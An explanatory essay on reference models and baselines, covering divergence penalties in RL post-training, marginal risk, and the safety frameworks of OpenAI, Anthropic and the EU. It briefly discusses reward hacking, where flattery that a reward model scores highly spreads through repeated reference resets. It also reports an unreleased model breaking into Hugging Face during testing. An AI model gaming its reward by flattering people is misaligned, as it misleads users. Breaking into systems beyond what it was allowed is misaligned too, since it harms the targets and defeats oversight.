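Learning can eventually stop if the reference model stays fixed from the start of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later work, describes this happening in training on tasks with checkable answers. After a few hundred steps, the model's accumulated divergence from the reference outweighs the reward in the objective. In 2025, researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia introduced Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained.

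*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that scores on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, dropped sharply when the researchers extended their first training run without such a reset. In other cases without a reset, progress levelled off and the divergence suddenly rose. Resetting restored stability, but it also cleared the optimizer's state, the running record that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each update. So these runs don't show how much of the recovery came from moving the baseline.

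The formula shows why moving it could help. The best policy under the objective multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives the favoured answer 10% of the time, that answer earns 1 point and any other earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Training can then raise the favoured answer to 23% and no further. But if the developers make the result the new reference and train again, it keeps rising:

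| Round | Chance of the favoured answer | Divergence from the latest reference | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The three steps add up to about 0.31, but the model is now 1.00 away from where it began. Developers who looked only at the current penalty would miss most of the change. That is harmless if the favoured answer is correct, but the numbers would be the same if the answer were flattery that the reward model scores as high quality.

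After $i$ rounds, the best policy is the same as with the original reference and a weight of $\beta/i$, so a developer could try lowering the weight instead of resetting the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering the weight in stages worked notably better than keeping it constant, but not as well as resets. The paper's explanation is that real training doesn't go directly to the best policy. Along the way, a recent reference keeps the model near answers found to be good in the last round, while a weak penalty towards a distant reference lets it drift.

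With more steps between resets, a small model trained for 1,500 steps on a summarisation task got more "gold" reward (the score meant to represent true quality) for a given amount of divergence.

Some developers drop the penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, they keep training stable with methods such as *clipping*, which limits how much the model can gain from changing an answer's probability in one update. Clipping compares the model with the version that produced the latest answers, so training still has a baseline, but it changes almost continuously.

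### Changed words and changed worlds

A reference policy resembles the baselines in research on side effects, but the divergence from it measures changes in what a model writes, not in what happens as a result. Suppose an assistant that manages files greets the user with "Hello" 90% of the time and "Hi" the other 10%, and training reverses those percentages. The divergence is 1.76. If training instead makes the assistant ten times as likely to delete the wrong folder, raising the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the divergence is only 0.0014, less than a thousandth as much.

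The reference for a divergence penalty is an earlier model, not a no-op. If that model deleted the wrong folder one time in ten, the new model can keep doing so without penalty. The penalty also discourages any unfamiliar method, even one that works better. Safe policy improvement would allow such a method, because it compares the new policy with the old one by their results.

Developers can calculate the divergence from the two models' probabilities, so they don't have to forecast a world without the model. The model also has no reason to take the sushi off the belt.

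### The risk that one more model adds

Release rules usually focus on *marginal risk*, the risk that a new system adds to that from existing systems and tools. The argument for this is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can get equal help elsewhere. For example, a chatbot that explains something found in every chemistry textbook adds little risk, and refusing to release it would deprive many people of a useful tool.

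The objection is that small additions accumulate, as they did for the self-torturer. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 10 in a million with the tools available in a fixed year, and five companies then each release a model that raises that chance by 2 in a million.

| Release | Total risk (per million) | Added since the previous release | Added since the fixed year |
|---|---|---|---|
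| First | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 20 | 2 | 10 |

A rule that lets each release add at most 3 permits all five, which doubles the total risk, while a rule that allows a total rise of 5 since the fixed year blocks the third release. The third company could fairly complain that its model adds no more risk than the first one did, and that blocking it would only keep the risk at 14 rather than return it to 10.

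The marginal figure can even be zero for everyone. If two companies are about to release equally capable models, either can truthfully claim that holding back alone would change nothing, as could either of the two gangsters with orders to kill the same politician. The marginal figure is still the right one for a company that can control only its own release, but it doesn't show whether the total has become too high.

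### OpenAI's two baselines

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), judges whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with baselines from fixed dates. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the comparison is with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. Because the dates are fixed, the release of later chatbots doesn't raise the baselines and make a new model look harmless by comparison.

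To decide how strong the safeguards must be, OpenAI also looks at its competitors. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if:

- the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change; and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause, but the third condition prevents one kind of race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 90 on some scale and a rival's rate 60. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 61. If the rival has the same clause, it can't respond by lowering its own, because OpenAI's are still stronger. A company without such a clause could still drop to 30, which would give the other two a reason to follow.

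The first condition has to prevent that, and whether it does depends largely on what "increase" means. If OpenAI compares the risk with what it was just before each adjustment, several small increases could each pass. The framework also allows comparisons with rivals when OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. One factor they consider is the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, and the three conditions don't apply to that judgement.

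Some thresholds need no baseline because they set a fixed level of capability, which stays the same whatever rivals release. A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

This threshold helped prompt OpenAI to revise its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had found its coming model, Astra, might be Critical. Another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI concluded that its framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The existing thresholds remained in use, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the first Critical model under them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,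 published on 28 September, set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. It said that a framework to codify them was still in progress.

### Anthropic's separation of company and industry

Anthropic once promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change by saying that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

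The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic commits to following them where it is confident that the other relevant developers are too.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this changes the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with a lower level and adds more if others do or if it has a clear lead. If two companies each change their safeguards only after the other does, both will stay where they started, so the starting point could decide whether they end up with strong or weak safeguards. Anthropic has partly guarded against the weaker outcome by keeping its existing protections and promising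 a significant effort to match a rival's better ones where the cost is similar.

Anthropic's older policy also allowed exceptions based on competitors. The first version mentioned only an "extreme emergency", while the second covered any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund argue that keeping a promise to pause alongside such an exception would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it is better to state the commitment's limits openly, though they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without giving anything in return.

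Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports that estimate both overall and marginal risk, so it can report that total risk is too high and still explain why it is going ahead. If a decision depends partly on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. In April 2026, version 3.2 allowed the trust to request an outside review, according to Anthropic's list of changes. These checks are useful because Anthropic both estimates the marginal risk and profits from the release.

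Anthropic uses old baselines for some of its thresholds too. For new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, it asks whether a model can replace experts a team would otherwise need, and gives a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of the baseline. For AI research, one test is whether the rate of progress has doubled, or will double, compared with the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. If progress sped up by 40% a year, it would reach double the original rate within three years, but a comparison with the previous year would never show a doubling.

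### Reference models in the European Union

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, compares one model with another. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model* if three conditions hold:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the risk in question;
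- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences; and
- nothing else known about the new model suggests a material increase in risk.

The company doesn't then have to arrange independent outside evaluations of the model for that risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that such models may also be exempt from publishing summaries of safety documents. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. If the company demonstrates that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it has little extra work to do on them.

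A rival's reckless release can't lower this standard, because the reference model must meet three conditions. The company must have built the model or know it as well as its own. There must be no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable. It must also either have been through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The second option uses the market at that date as a starting-state baseline.

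Small increases could still add up if each model could serve as the reference for the next. The requirement for a full assessment seems to prevent this, since a model that used the exemptions has skipped part of the assessment, but the Code doesn't explicitly forbid it. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

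The comparison is also made one model at a time, so ten models that are each as safe as the reference could all qualify, even though together they might reach far more people than the reference did.

The AI Act uses a moving baseline. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that wording alone, a model could drop out of the category as others overtook it, even if it remained just as useful to an attacker.

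### Old dates and overall limits

A baseline with a fixed date prevents this kind of drift but becomes harder to use over time. To measure help "relative to the tools of 2021", testers need a comparison group that works without anything newer, and fewer people now work that way. The result also doesn't show how much a company could still prevent by withholding its model.

Controlling total risk requires rules that cover every major developer. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are meant to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low" across all of them, and the company thinks outside bodies, probably governments, would have to decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

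OpenAI has proposed limiting capabilities instead, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary published in December. Developers would agree on how far their systems may exceed human abilities and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The proposal does not specify the first limit. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable. If people became more capable mainly by using AI, each generation of systems would help raise the limit for the next.
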